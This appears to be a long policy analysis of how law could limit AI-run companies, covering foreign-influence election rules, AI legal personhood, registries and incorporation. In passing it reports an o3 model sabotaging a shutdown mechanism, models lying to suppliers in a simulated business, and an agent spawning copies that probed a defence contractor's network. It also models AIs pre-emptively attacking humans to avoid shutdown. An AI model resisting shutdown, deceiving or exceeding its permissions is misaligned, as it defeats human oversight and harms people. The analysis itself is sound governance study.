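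The ruling covers donations and advertisements that expressly support or oppose a candidate. Foreigners may still pay for advertisements about issues, and the court did not decide whether Congress could stop them from lobbying. Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter campaign finance rules, complains in *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* that foreign governments can spend millions if they avoid phrases such as "Vote for". If a ban on political spending by AI-run companies had the same limits, such a company could still pay for advertisements attacking a senator's tax plan a week before the election, as long as they did not tell anyone how to vote.

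The federal ban also leaves out ballot measures, so some states have banned foreign spending on them. A federal appeals court upheld Ohio's ban in 2024.

### States that counted foreign shares

Several states and cities went beyond the federal rule by treating an American company as foreign-influenced if foreigners owned even a small part of it. Seattle passed its law after Amazon spent about $1.5 million on the city's 2019 council elections.

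| Law | Companies it treats as foreign-influenced | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska, 2018 | Threshold of 5 percent foreign ownership | Apparently no constitutional challenge by July 2025 |
| Seattle, 2020 | One foreign owner with 1 percent, or several with 5 percent together | Apparently no constitutional challenge by July 2025 |
| Minnesota, 2023 | The same thresholds, or a foreign investor takes part in political decisions | A federal judge permanently blocked it in February 2025 |
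| Maine, 2023 | A foreign government, or a company it mostly owns, has 5 percent or takes part in political decisions | A federal judge permanently blocked important parts in autumn 2026 |
| Connecticut, 2024 | Several foreign owners with 20 percent together, or a foreign owner takes part in political decisions | The state's elections commission has issued a ruling applying it |

Supporters of Minnesota's law relied on Kavanaugh's reasoning. The campaign group Clean Elections Minnesota (2024) argued in a brief that the law protected the state's self-government and that companies do not all have the same constitutional right to spend on elections.

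Minnesota's foreign-ownership thresholds covered most large companies. In *Minnesota Chamber of Commerce v. Choi* (2025), federal district judge Eric Tostrud cited a study of 111 S&P 500 companies showing that foreigners together owned more than 5 percent of the shares in 98 percent of them. The law would also have stopped the Lake of the Woods Cannabis Company from backing candidates who support legal cannabis, because a Canadian owned 19.5 percent of its shares.

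The state could not name a foreign minority shareholder who had influenced a company's election spending in Minnesota. Its expert witness testified that such influence was probably happening but would be secret. Some of the state's examples involved majority owners in other states. Tostrud compared this to citing a driver who went 100 miles per hour in California as a reason for a 25-mile-per-hour limit across Minnesota. Doug Loon writes in *Chamber secures legal victory to protect businesses' rights in Minnesota* that the state did not appeal. The court awarded the chamber $706,856 in legal fees (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Commerce Group Gets Fees in Political Contribution Row*).

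Maine's law came out of a fight over a power line from Canada. Central Maine Power and its affiliates spent nearly $73 million on state campaigns in ten years, partly to defend the line and partly to defeat a plan for a public takeover of the company's assets. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund indirectly owned between 7 and 11 percent of the company, enough to trigger the law's ban, which applies at 5 percent. About 86 percent of voters approved the law. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Corporate and Securities Law Experts*, Sarah Haan argued on behalf of a group of scholars that the threshold was not arbitrary. Maine also argued that managers try to anticipate what their largest shareholders want.

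In July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit kept a temporary block on Maine's law in place in *Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission on Governmental Ethics*. The judges saw no evidence that Qatar had tried to influence the company, which had obvious reasons of its own to spend. They preferred Maine's other test, whether a foreign government actually took part in the decision, because it was based on conduct, but they thought Maine had drafted it too broadly. The following year the district court made part of the block permanent, according to *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's* decision (Erikson, 2026).

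The Supreme Court has also been moving against limits on election money. In June 2026, its conservative majority struck down limits on party spending in federal elections (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on party spending in federal elections*).

### Replacing the foreigner with an AI

An AI owns no shares, so an ownership threshold cannot identify a company that an AI controls. The FEC's rule on decisions is easier to adapt, but replacing "foreign national" with "AI system" would produce a ban on conduct by software, which the FEC cannot fine. The duty would have to fall on the company. As an illustration, not the text of a bill, the rule might read:

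> A company may not pay for election activity if an AI system directed, dictated, controlled, or directly or indirectly participated in the decision.

Congress would have to pass this itself, because the FEC's regulation carries out a law about foreigners.

Suppose three Americans own the kitchenware company and make up its board. Its AI proposes a political budget of $400,000, most of it for advertisements against a Senate candidate who wants a tariff on imported pans. The directors, who have approved the AI's last forty proposals, read a two-page summary and approve this one too.

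The spending is legal today if the company does not coordinate it with another candidate. If the foreign-influence rule were extended to AI, the spending would be illegal because the AI participated in the decision. The directors' final say would not be a defense, just as it was not for Wheatland Tube. The spending would be illegal even if the directors cut the budget in half, because the AI would still have participated.

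A narrower rule could apply only when an AI directs or decides the spending. Federal security rules contain similar wording: eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* asks whether a foreign interest has the power to "direct or decide" matters at a company with access to classified information. The two versions would treat the kitchenware company differently:

| What the company does | Ban on any AI participation | Ban only if an AI directs or decides |
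| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI buys the advertisements without asking anyone | Illegal | Illegal |
| The AI proposes the budget and the directors approve it | Illegal | Depends on whether the directors really decided |
| The directors choose the candidate and the amount, and the AI writes and places the advertisements | Probably illegal | Legal |
| A director asks the AI which candidates support the tariff, and then the board decides | Probably illegal | Legal |

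The broad version would punish a director for using an AI to look something up. The narrow version avoids that, but it most needs to cover companies whose human directors front for an AI. Whether it did would depend on how carefully those directors considered the AI's proposal. Congress could borrow Minnesota's requirement that a chief executive certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and have the executive certify that a citizen or permanent resident chose the candidate and the amount. A careless chief executive could still sign, and investigators would have to prove that the certification was false.

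### Is an AI an outsider?

An AI is outside the political community that Kavanaugh described. It cannot vote, sit on a jury or join the army, and it will not have to live with the results of the election. Kavanaugh quoted Justice Stevens, who wrote that the founders feared foreigners because foreigners had "no basic investment in the well-being of the country". That description also fits a profit-seeking AI on rented servers fairly well.

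Other parts of Kavanaugh's reasoning fit AI less well. He relied on the government's especially wide powers over foreigners, and an American-made program is not a foreigner. An AI also owes no loyalty to another country, and the closest equivalent would be loyalty to its developer or to an aim it picked up in training. If a Chinese lab trained a model to favour certain candidates, the lab would arguably be participating indirectly in the decisions of any American company that followed the model's advice. The existing rule might then apply, though a violation would be hard to prove.

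The company's American owners are a bigger obstacle to extending the rule. Kavanaugh counted American companies as members of the political community, and the kitchenware company has three American owners. Supporters could reply that the company could still spend if its directors made the decision themselves, just as Wheatland Tube could have donated without Zekelman's involvement. Opponents could say that Zekelman was a person with interests of his own, while the AI is a tool the owners chose.

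Judge Seth Aframe's separate opinion in the Maine case supports the opponents. He wrote that every speaker draws on outside information, and that the government may not silence Americans because it dislikes where their ideas came from. On this view, the government may exclude a foreigner who takes part in an election, but not an American whom a foreigner has persuaded. If an AI's proposal is only information, directors who adopt it are exercising their own right to speak. If the AI has political aims of its own and the directors approve whatever it proposes, it looks more like a participant in the election. A court would want evidence of such aims, and Minnesota lost partly because it offered only possibilities.

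The analogy is strongest for ownerless entities. Kavanaugh distinguished foreigners from American citizens and "entities made up of such citizens", and an ownerless AI-run company is not made up of citizens. In *Citizens United*, the majority left open whether the government could restrict political spending by companies funded mostly by foreigners. A company with no human owners or directors is arguably further outside the political community than one that foreigners mostly own.

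*Bluman* also weakens the argument that such a company's speech should be protected because voters have a right to hear it. The court upheld the ban without discussing New Yorkers' interest in reading Bluman's flyers.

A ban on ownerless entities would have to exempt charities and foundations, which often have no owners but do have human boards. It could do this by covering only entities that no citizen or permanent resident owns or governs. A founder could then avoid the ban by giving 1 percent of the company to a friend who is a citizen. Congress could respond by requiring citizens and permanent residents to own or govern most of the company. Courts rejected Minnesota's threshold because it silenced companies with a small foreign minority of owners, whereas this one would apply only where citizens and permanent residents were in the minority. But a founder could still meet it by giving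 60 percent to a friend who paid no attention to the company.

Some ownerless companies might already count as foreign. In cases about which courts can hear a dispute, the Supreme Court treats a company's main place of business as the place from which its officers direct it. If a judge applied that test to the rules on foreign influence, a Delaware company whose AI ran on servers in Iceland might count as foreign.

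### What courts would object to

The broad version, a ban on any AI participation, would probably fail for the same reason as Minnesota's law. Many companies use AI to research, draft or plan, so the ban could silence most of them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called the state's clause about foreign investors who participate "directly or indirectly" almost boundless. But the judge also cited the FEC's regulation, which contains nearly the same words, as a less restrictive alternative.

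The federal regulation restricts foreigners but still lets the company spend on elections, while Minnesota's law barred the company itself from spending. A rule about AI cannot work quite like the federal one, because it could punish only the company. It could come close by letting the company spend once a citizen had made the decision.

Requiring a human decision would raise another objection, because the government would be telling companies how to make decisions. In 2012 the First Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a Puerto Rican law that set procedures unions and companies had to follow before spending on campaigns. The judges thought the law interfered too much in how organisations govern themselves. Supporters of an AI rule could answer that requiring one human decision is a much smaller burden than Puerto Rico's procedures.

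### Registration instead of a ban

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, largely to expose Nazi propaganda. Anyone who does political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, political party, company or person generally has to register with the Attorney General, report the payments and activities, and label the material they distribute. The law does not stop them from saying anything. In 1951 a federal judge upheld it because it merely required people "to identify themselves", and Aframe cites later rulings that agree.

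FARA would suit human-fronted entities well because it applies to the American who acts for somebody else. Under an AI version, a director or lobbyist who carried out an AI's political decisions would register as its agent. The filing could list the company that supplies the AI, the people who can change its instructions, and the amount spent. FARA also covers lobbying, which the federal election ban does not. An AI version could therefore cover the kitchenware company's weekly emails to Congress, which probably would not appear in the present lobbying register.

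Disclosure rules also have a better record in court. In the Minnesota case, Tostrud noted that the state had not explained why they would be inadequate. Campaign Legal Center's *Amicus Brief in Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission* (2026), which supported Maine's law, sought to preserve its disclosure requirements along with its ban on spending by foreign governments.

The definition would still have to exclude companies that only use AI for tasks such as drafting a letter to a senator. If they all had to register, the few companies that an AI runs would be hard to find among them. Requiring registration only above, say, $50,000 a year in political spending would shorten the list, but lobbying by AI is so cheap that Congress would also need a threshold based on the number of messages sent.

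Officials can also abuse a register. The organisation in the 1951 ruling was the Peace Information Center, which campaigned against nuclear weapons. The government prosecuted its chairman, the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, for failing to register as a foreign agent. The judge acquitted him for lack of evidence, but the group had already disbanded. If the rules covered AI-run entities, an official who disliked a campaign group could accuse it of taking orders from its AI software.

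## Would legal personhood speed up the accumulation of power or slow it?

Legal personhood would speed up the accumulation of power if it let AI systems keep their earnings permanently. Personhood could slow the accumulation if it came with a public register, assets that courts can seize and a ban on buying political influence. People disagree partly because they have different kinds of personhood in mind, but they also disagree about how an AI would respond to punishment.

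### Harari's key

In his June 2026 reply to Milei, quoted at length in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa*, Harari compares legal personhood to an all-purpose key. He accepts that AI agents with legal personhood could start many ventures and create enormous wealth, but says it would also let them into the financial and political systems. He presumes that non-human corporations could even donate to political campaigns.

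He expects AI corporations to become experts in legal loopholes, and thinks the threat of prison would not deter them. In his account, a human chief executive fears bankruptcy but dreads ten years in prison even more, because a living creature cares more about freedom and happiness than about the company. An AI chief executive would have only the fear of bankruptcy, which would end its existence, so it would presumably do anything to stay solvent.

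The last step of this argument partly undermines the rest, because an AI that dreads bankruptcy has a reason to avoid large fines, at least while it has money. Fines would deter it less once the money has nearly gone. If the kitchenware company has $50,000 left and owes $60,000, a fine for selling untested pans costs it nothing it was going to keep. Directors of human-run companies close to failure face the same temptation, but they can still go to prison. An AI with copies running other companies might not mind bankruptcy at all, which would make it harder to deter than Harari supposes.

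### What a company already provides

An AI whose human owner approves everything can already do most of what Harari fears. The kitchenware company can own property, sue and, in the United States, pay for election advertising. If Bayern is right about memberless LLCs, an AI could do these things with no owner at all. On this view, a fight over personhood distracts from the power that AIs can already gain through companies.

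The view is persuasive about what an AI can do, but it leaves out the fact that a human owner can take the money out at any time. In theory, an owner might give a successful AI manager a kind of salary by letting it spend part of the company's assets on its own goals, but the owner could stop whenever they liked. An entity that needs generations to build a great fortune is unlikely to have a succession of owners who never withdraw the money. Personhood would therefore add little to an AI-run company's power this year, but it might add a great deal over a century.

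Some legal theorists doubt that law matters much, because people who gain from cooperating work out their own rules. Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) found that neighbours often settle disputes by custom. By the same reasoning, people would honour bargains with useful AIs even if no statute required it. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) answers that custom works in small communities whose members keep meeting. Between strangers, a judge is unlikely to enforce a contract that the law does not recognise, and an AI developer is unlikely to give an obsolete model its own bank account.

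### The algorithmic corporation

Personhood might also make AI systems easier to punish. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out a cluster of cheap ones to probe nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI was responsible or even how many there were.

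A court would need to know which human was behind the AI, which the three scholars call "thin" identity. To deter the AI itself, it would also need to know which systems share the same goals, or "thick" identity. They compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. For the kitchenware company it would work like this:

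1. A human founder enters the company in a public register as its owner. If the founder sells it, the sale takes effect only when the register shows the new owner.
2. The founder gives an AI manager a master key, a secret digital code that signs the company's decisions.
3. The manager issues limited keys to other AIs. One key might allow an AI to read stock levels, and another to spend up to $100 on packing tape. The manager can cancel them at any time.
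4. Before shipping an order, a supplier's computer checks the key against the register, which takes less than a second. An order above the key's limit fails, like a card payment above the credit limit.
5. Any action signed with a valid key counts as the company's own. The company cannot blame a rogue helper, because the helper has no legal existence.
6. If the company injures someone, a court can make it pay from its assets. If the money runs out, the company can no longer buy computing, and the AIs that run it stop.

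The fixed identity therefore belongs to the company. The company could replace all its AI systems and still owe the same debts, and no court would have to decide whether seventeen copies were one agent or seventeen. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs to settle this themselves, since a manager that gives the master key to an AI with different goals will lose the company's money. Companies that make this mistake would fail, and the survivors would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

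The owners would have limited liability, with the usual exceptions for sham companies and for people who ordered or carelessly caused the harm. The scholars think registration should eventually be compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check a key beforehand, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Businesses that failed to check might have to share the liability.

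The register would improve on the current situation, in which a company fronted by a human need not disclose that an AI is in charge. It is less certain that the incentives would work. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, so an AI does not automatically guard its company's money. Competition would eventually eliminate such managers, but only after they had lost the owner's money and perhaps harmed customers. The threat of closure also would not deter a company set up to commit a single profitable fraud. The scholars suggest that customers might refuse to deal with companies that look unable to pay for damage, but compulsory insurance would also protect people who never chose to deal with the company, such as the pedestrian.

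A-corps might also grow very rich. Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that this would create an AI oligarchy by arguing that, without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. An A-corp's assets would be visible, so governments could tax them and share out the proceeds. The tax might discourage work less than a tax on people does, since AIs may not value leisure. Voters could also ban AI-run companies from critical sectors, or let them grow only as they built a record of trustworthiness.

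This answer works if voters still hold the most power in the economy, but it is less convincing if gradual disempowerment has weakened them. A rich A-corp would have a strong reason to campaign against the tax. A-corps also have human shareholders, so their success could produce a human oligarchy. That problem is familiar and probably easier to handle, since human shareholders can vote, die and be imprisoned.

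### A game about trade and war

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, go further in their other article, and would let AIs hold property, make contracts and sue for injuries in their own right. Their main fear is violence. An AI as capable as a person, with goals that differ from its owner's, can expect the owner to switch it off or retrain it, which gives it a reason to strike first. They describe the situation as a game in which each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disable the other for good, or leave the other alone:

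| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking a hostile one yields 1,000 instead of nothing. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. A peace treaty would not prevent this, because after a successful attack there would be no court in which to sue.

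A right not to be switched off might not solve the problem either. Suppose humans earn 5,000 by controlling AIs completely and give the AIs 1,500 of it through better treatment. The AIs then do better by submitting than by fighting, which would earn them 1,000, and the humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. But if complete control is worth only 3,999, the humans cannot give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000.

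Contracts create new value instead of dividing what exists. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. In the model, each side earns a payoff of 3 per trade, and a court can enforce each trade because it is small. The two sides can also keep trading indefinitely, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

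Salib and Goldstein stress that their numbers are only illustrative. They leave out impatience, saying that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That holds only for very patient players. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less to a player than the one before, all future trades are worth only 3,000 in total, however long the game lasts. Trade beats a successful attack only if the loss in value is below 0.06 percent per trade. With a trade every day, a player could discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still prefer trading to attacking. With one trade a month, the limit is less than 1 percent a year.

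Fear has the same effect as impatience, since a player who might be attacked tomorrow has less reason to value future trades. The game must also have no known last round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even then, a side that expects an attack should attack first. They hope granting rights would signal that humans intend to trade.

People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 instead, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason if it was short of computer chips, because people don't need chips to survive. If it was short of energy, it would do better to take the energy that keeps people alive than to hire them.

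The game is about avoiding war, and it allows AIs to become immensely rich in peacetime. Salib and Goldstein would therefore pair the rights with duties, including bans on buying weapons or political influence and on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight. They argue that these duties only work if AIs also have rights, because an AI with savings has something to lose by breaking a rule, unlike one that expects its owner to shut it down anyway. This is a good reply to Harari's point about prison. Salib and Goldstein add that penalties should reflect how far an offence moved the AI towards being ungovernable, since an offence such as secretly buying a newspaper might do no measurable harm for years.

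### Economic rights without political ones

Many people have economic rights without political ones. American courts, for example, enforce the contracts of immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments rarely tax such people so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefit of trading with them. AIs' property might therefore be secure even if they could not vote. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether giving AIs political rights would make people safer, but they oppose giving AIs rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction.

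Economic rights would be hard to separate from political ones. An AI with money but no vote could still pay lobbyists, and American courts might protect its election spending as they protect a company's. Immigrants also have a stake in the country that AIs lack. To deny AIs political rights, a legislature would need to pass a ban like the one Salib and Goldstein suggest, and the ban would have to survive in court.

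An even more limited option is to identify AI systems without making them persons. A car's number plate identifies its owner, but the car cannot own anything. A register of AI agents could work the same way, with each number linked to a human or company that pays for any damage. Arbel and colleagues think such schemes solve only half the problem, because they let courts punish the owner but not the AI. Punishing owners may be enough as long as they can control their AIs.

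### Who keeps the money, and who could end it

| Arrangement | Who keeps the profits | Who pays for harm | Political rights in the United States | How to end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI as a full legal person | The AI | The AI, up to what it owns | At least a company's, perhaps more | A new law, and probably a court hearing |
| Human-fronted company | The human owner | The company, and perhaps the human who approved | A company's, including election spending | The owner dismisses the AI |
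| A-corp | The human owner | The A-corp, then the owner in some cases | A company's, unless the law that creates it says otherwise | The owner closes it, or a court dissolves it |
| AI with economic rights only | The AI | The AI, up to what it owns | None by statute, but courts might add some | A new law, and probably a court hearing |
| Registered AI without personhood | The owner | The owner | None of its own | An official cancels the registration |

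The arrangements in which the AI keeps the profits are also the hardest to end. Salib and Goldstein concede that granting rights might create a point of no return. They expect people to unite in withdrawing the rights if AIs did something frightening, such as attempting a violent takeover. That seems right about violence, but a company that slowly became rich and influential might never do anything frightening, and many people might work for it by the time they became worried.

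Supporters of AI rights disagree about how secure those rights should be. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own the computing they need and their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with property rights as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. A government could then hardly ever take an AI's computers away, however powerful the AI became. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) finds no substantive obstacle in existing law to switching off an AI that has rights, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's. Alexander and colleagues note that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. An official could therefore pause a dangerous AI before holding a hearing, which isn't possible with a human suspect.

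Switching off an AI would not settle who gets its money. Legislators could decide that in the law that grants the rights, and they could reserve the power to change the terms later. In 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not rewrite the charter of Dartmouth College, because the charter was a contract. American states responded by writing a right to amend charters into their company laws.

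### Counting copies

If each running copy of an AI could vote, anyone able to rent enough computers could buy an election. In a town with 10,000 human voters, an AI that could afford to run 10,001 copies on polling day would outvote everyone else, and could delete the copies that evening. "One person, one vote" works because nobody can make new voters quickly. Children take eighteen years to reach voting age, and may then vote against their parents.

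Other ways of counting have similar flaws. If each model had one vote, a developer could release 10,001 slightly different models. If each registered company had one vote, an AI could outvote the town by spending about $700,000 to register companies at $70 each. Giving one vote to each set of goals would come closest to the purpose of voting, but nobody can reliably determine an AI's goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of a model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, and doubt that anyone could easily say whether they would cooperate or compete.

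Copying also defeats limits that apply per person, such as the American cap on donations to candidates, if each copy counts as a person. A limit proportional to wealth or profit, like India's cap on company donations, is harder to evade. An AI that split one company into a thousand would also split the profit, so the total the companies could donate would stay the same. Splitting wouldn't reduce a flat tax on wealth either, but if the tax exempted each person's first million dollars, an AI could lower its tax by splitting up.

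Copies can also evade punishment. If two copies want the same thing and do not care which of them achieves it, one can take the blame while the other keeps the money. The A-corp handles this well within a single company, because the copies share its assets and lose them together. A copy in a second company would need its own money, and a court could try to recover anything the first company had sent it to escape a debt.

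### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Harari disagrees with Salib and Goldstein mainly about whether financial penalties would control an AI. Researchers could begin to test this now by adding fines to Andon Labs' simulated vending business, which had no police and in which models lied to suppliers. They could vary the size of the fines and the chance of getting caught, then see whether the models lied less as the expected fine rose. A model that suspected a test might behave better than it would in a real company, so researchers would need to check the results against real businesses.

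A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives some evidence of what an AI treats as its own survival. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions included a statement that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues, who cite the experiment, infer that some models may care about their copies, though the models may simply have reacted to more dramatic wording. Whether models care about their copies matters because the threat of closing one company will not deter an AI that regards its copies elsewhere as itself.

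Whether AIs would run short of chips or energy first is also a factual question, though nobody can answer it until such AIs exist. Whether it would be acceptable for AIs to own most of the world's wealth if people also became richer is a question of values.

The claim that personhood hardly matters is easier to check. It assumes that human owners rarely overrule their AIs or withdraw the profits. AI-managed companies could record how often the owner rejects a proposal, takes out money or replaces the system. If owners still did these things regularly after ten years, ownership would be a restraint, and a law that let AIs own themselves would remove it.

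## Could limits on AI-run entities be enforced?

Governments could enforce limits on what AI-run entities do inside their borders, such as buying land or election advertisements. A rule that humans must run a company is much harder to enforce, because no public register records who makes a company's decisions and a company can register elsewhere to avoid it.

### Finding out who decides

A beneficial-ownership register lists the humans who ultimately own or control each company. Governments set up these registers mainly to fight money laundering. An investigator may find that a company in one country belongs to companies in two others, and can't trace the ownership further if those countries don't collect owners' names. The registers assume that every chain of ownership or control ends with a human. LoPucki quotes this assumption from a World Bank report: "A legal person can never be the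 ultimate controller".

In 2018 LoPucki thought an American register of company owners had little chance, citing an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1 percent chance of passing. Three years later Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned at least 25 percent of them or had substantial control. Companies began reporting in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

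Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The kitchenware company, formed in Delaware, would report nothing, while an Argentine automated company with an American warehouse would have to name any foreign owners. The law firm Butler Snow's *FinCEN finalizes changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) says the change is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for American companies. Congress has not repealed the Act, so a later Treasury could require American companies to report again.

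Since 2015, the European Union has required its members to collect information on who owns or controls companies. It opened the registers to the public in 2018, but the EU's Court of Justice ended general public access in 2022 on privacy grounds. A 2024 law gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. If nobody meets the ownership or control test, the company names its senior managers instead. An ownerless company run by an AI would therefore list whichever human held the required management post.

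Britain's company register is public, and Companies House, which runs it, has begun to check it. According to *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026), Companies House has moved more than 140,000 companies to a default address since March 2024 to prevent misuse. It is also verifying the identities of directors and owners.

Even perfect checks would miss a human owner who defers to an AI. The kitchenware company's entry would accurately name its founder as the owner of 100 percent, with a verified passport. LoPucki expected disclosure to force each algorithmic entity either to admit that an algorithm controlled it or to name a false owner. He cited investigators who found that front men usually confess when the police arrive. This may expose an ownerless entity that names a false owner, but the kitchenware founder really does own the company and take the profits, so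 there would be no false claim to confess.

Fagan argues that entities without human managers would hardly disturb accountability if their ownership were traceable, because existing rules already assign income and liability to owners. The owner's name is enough for some purposes, such as collecting tax, but an official enforcing a ban on AI control needs to know how the owner behaves.

That evidence would have to come from inside the company. Credit Connect's *Insolvency Service shuts two more businesses exploiting UK business register* describes two British firms that appeared to be controlled by a man whose name was not on the register. He denied knowing anything about them, but he held the lease on their address and had signed a rental agreement with one of them. An AI does not sign leases, but it leaves computing bills, messages and approval logs. If the founder approved 600 proposals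 in a month and spent four seconds on each, the log would be better evidence of who controlled the company than any register.

### Tying an AI's acts to a human

Several proposals call for identifying the AI agents themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for unique identifiers and time-limited credentials, so that others can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what permission. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry, designed at a workshop of 25 specialists, that works like vehicle number plates. A supplier would see only the agent's number, and the registry would reveal the person or company behind it if the agent caused harm and the law required disclosure.

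The workshop's version needs no new legislation, but checking is optional, so an agent with something to hide could deal with businesses that don't check. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would instead reward registration with legal protections and require agents in the top tier to post a bond. Arbel and colleagues, who propose the A-corp, think registration must eventually be compulsory.

Enforcement also faces gaps in technical standards and registration rules. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, found no technical standard covering the whole process by which one agent passes authority to another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU requires listed high-risk AI systems to be registered. The list includes screening job applicants but not managing a company.

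Even a complete system would mainly show who is answerable. The number on the kitchenware AI would lead to the company and, through it, to the founder. The founder might still oversee the AI in name only, a problem *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls "human oversight nominalism". Pearson adds in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that the trail may lead to a shell company with a properly recorded owner but no money to pay a claim.

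### Registering somewhere else

Under the American internal affairs doctrine, only the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among the company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders. The rule protects companies from conflicting demands. Without it, if California required seven directors and Delaware allowed one, a Delaware company with one director and a warehouse in California could follow Delaware law and still break California's.

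LoPucki argues that the internal affairs doctrine has grown to cover much more than relations inside a company, so the state of incorporation also decides who may form a company, what its founders must disclose and whether humans must take part in running it. States earn fees from incorporations, so a state that banned AI control would lose fees and still have AI-run companies from other states doing business there.

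A company can easily move its legal home to another jurisdiction because its physical operations can stay where they are. It can merge into a new company there, or sell its assets to the new company and dissolve. Of eight jurisdictions outside the United States that LoPucki surveyed, only Japan and China offered no legal way for a company to move in or out. LoPucki concludes that a ban on AI control of companies cannot work until nearly every jurisdiction adopts it.

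European law also gives founders some freedom to choose where to incorporate. In 1999 the Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did all its business in Denmark. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) shows how founders might use that freedom. Under its plan, an AI would run an operating company whose director is a holding company. The paper picks Cyprus or Malta partly because they accept companies as directors. But a human would control the holding company and could shut the AI down, so choosing a convenient jurisdiction need not mean avoiding oversight.

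LoPucki's survey also found some legal obstacles to AI-run entities. None of the eight jurisdictions allowed a company without members or shareholders, and five required a company that controlled another to appoint a human to act on its behalf. But the human's duties can be slight. In an Indian limited liability partnership, the required humans are responsible for filings and penalties, and an algorithm could hire people for that role.

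Delaware's plan for an artificial intelligence company (AIC) shows how competition for AI businesses affects a state that wants some control over them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that these businesses will move offshore unless the United States offers them a carefully regulated place to operate. Both have an interest in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and Nay's company leads the public-private partnership behind it. In the 30-month trial, each AIC would have one member responsible for keeping it adequately funded, and it would have to log its activities and tell the businesses it deals with that it is an AIC.

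These are useful conditions, but a founder who dislikes them can form an ordinary Delaware LLC and approve whatever the AI proposes. The trial would therefore mainly attract founders who want the publicity or fear a court would reject their ordinary LLC.

### What the host state still controls

LoPucki's argument is strongest against rules about who may run a company. A state has far more power over what a company does within its borders. Ohio cannot choose the board of a Delaware company, but it can tax the company's sales in Ohio, inspect its products and close its warehouse. LoPucki accepts that governments can seize local assets and set conditions for doing business, but observes that they seldom use these powers to regulate foreign companies. Arbel and colleagues think access to American customers and to computing would give the United States enough leverage over companies registered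 abroad.

Land is the easiest asset to control because it cannot be moved. Since 2022 Britain has required foreign companies that own land there to register their beneficial owners, and companies that do not comply have great difficulty selling their land. A legislature could require the same companies to declare whether a human makes their decisions. Elections are also tied to a place, and Hawaii's new law on election spending applies to out-of-state companies that do business in Hawaii.

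Banks' identity checks are a weaker barrier than they should be. LoPucki describes how the political scientist J.C. Sharman formed a Nevada company whose papers did not mention him and opened an online account for it at one of the five largest American banks. The bank accepted a scan of a driving licence with an old address. Sharman and colleagues later sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to firms in 181 countries, and almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification. Banks may have tightened their checks since.

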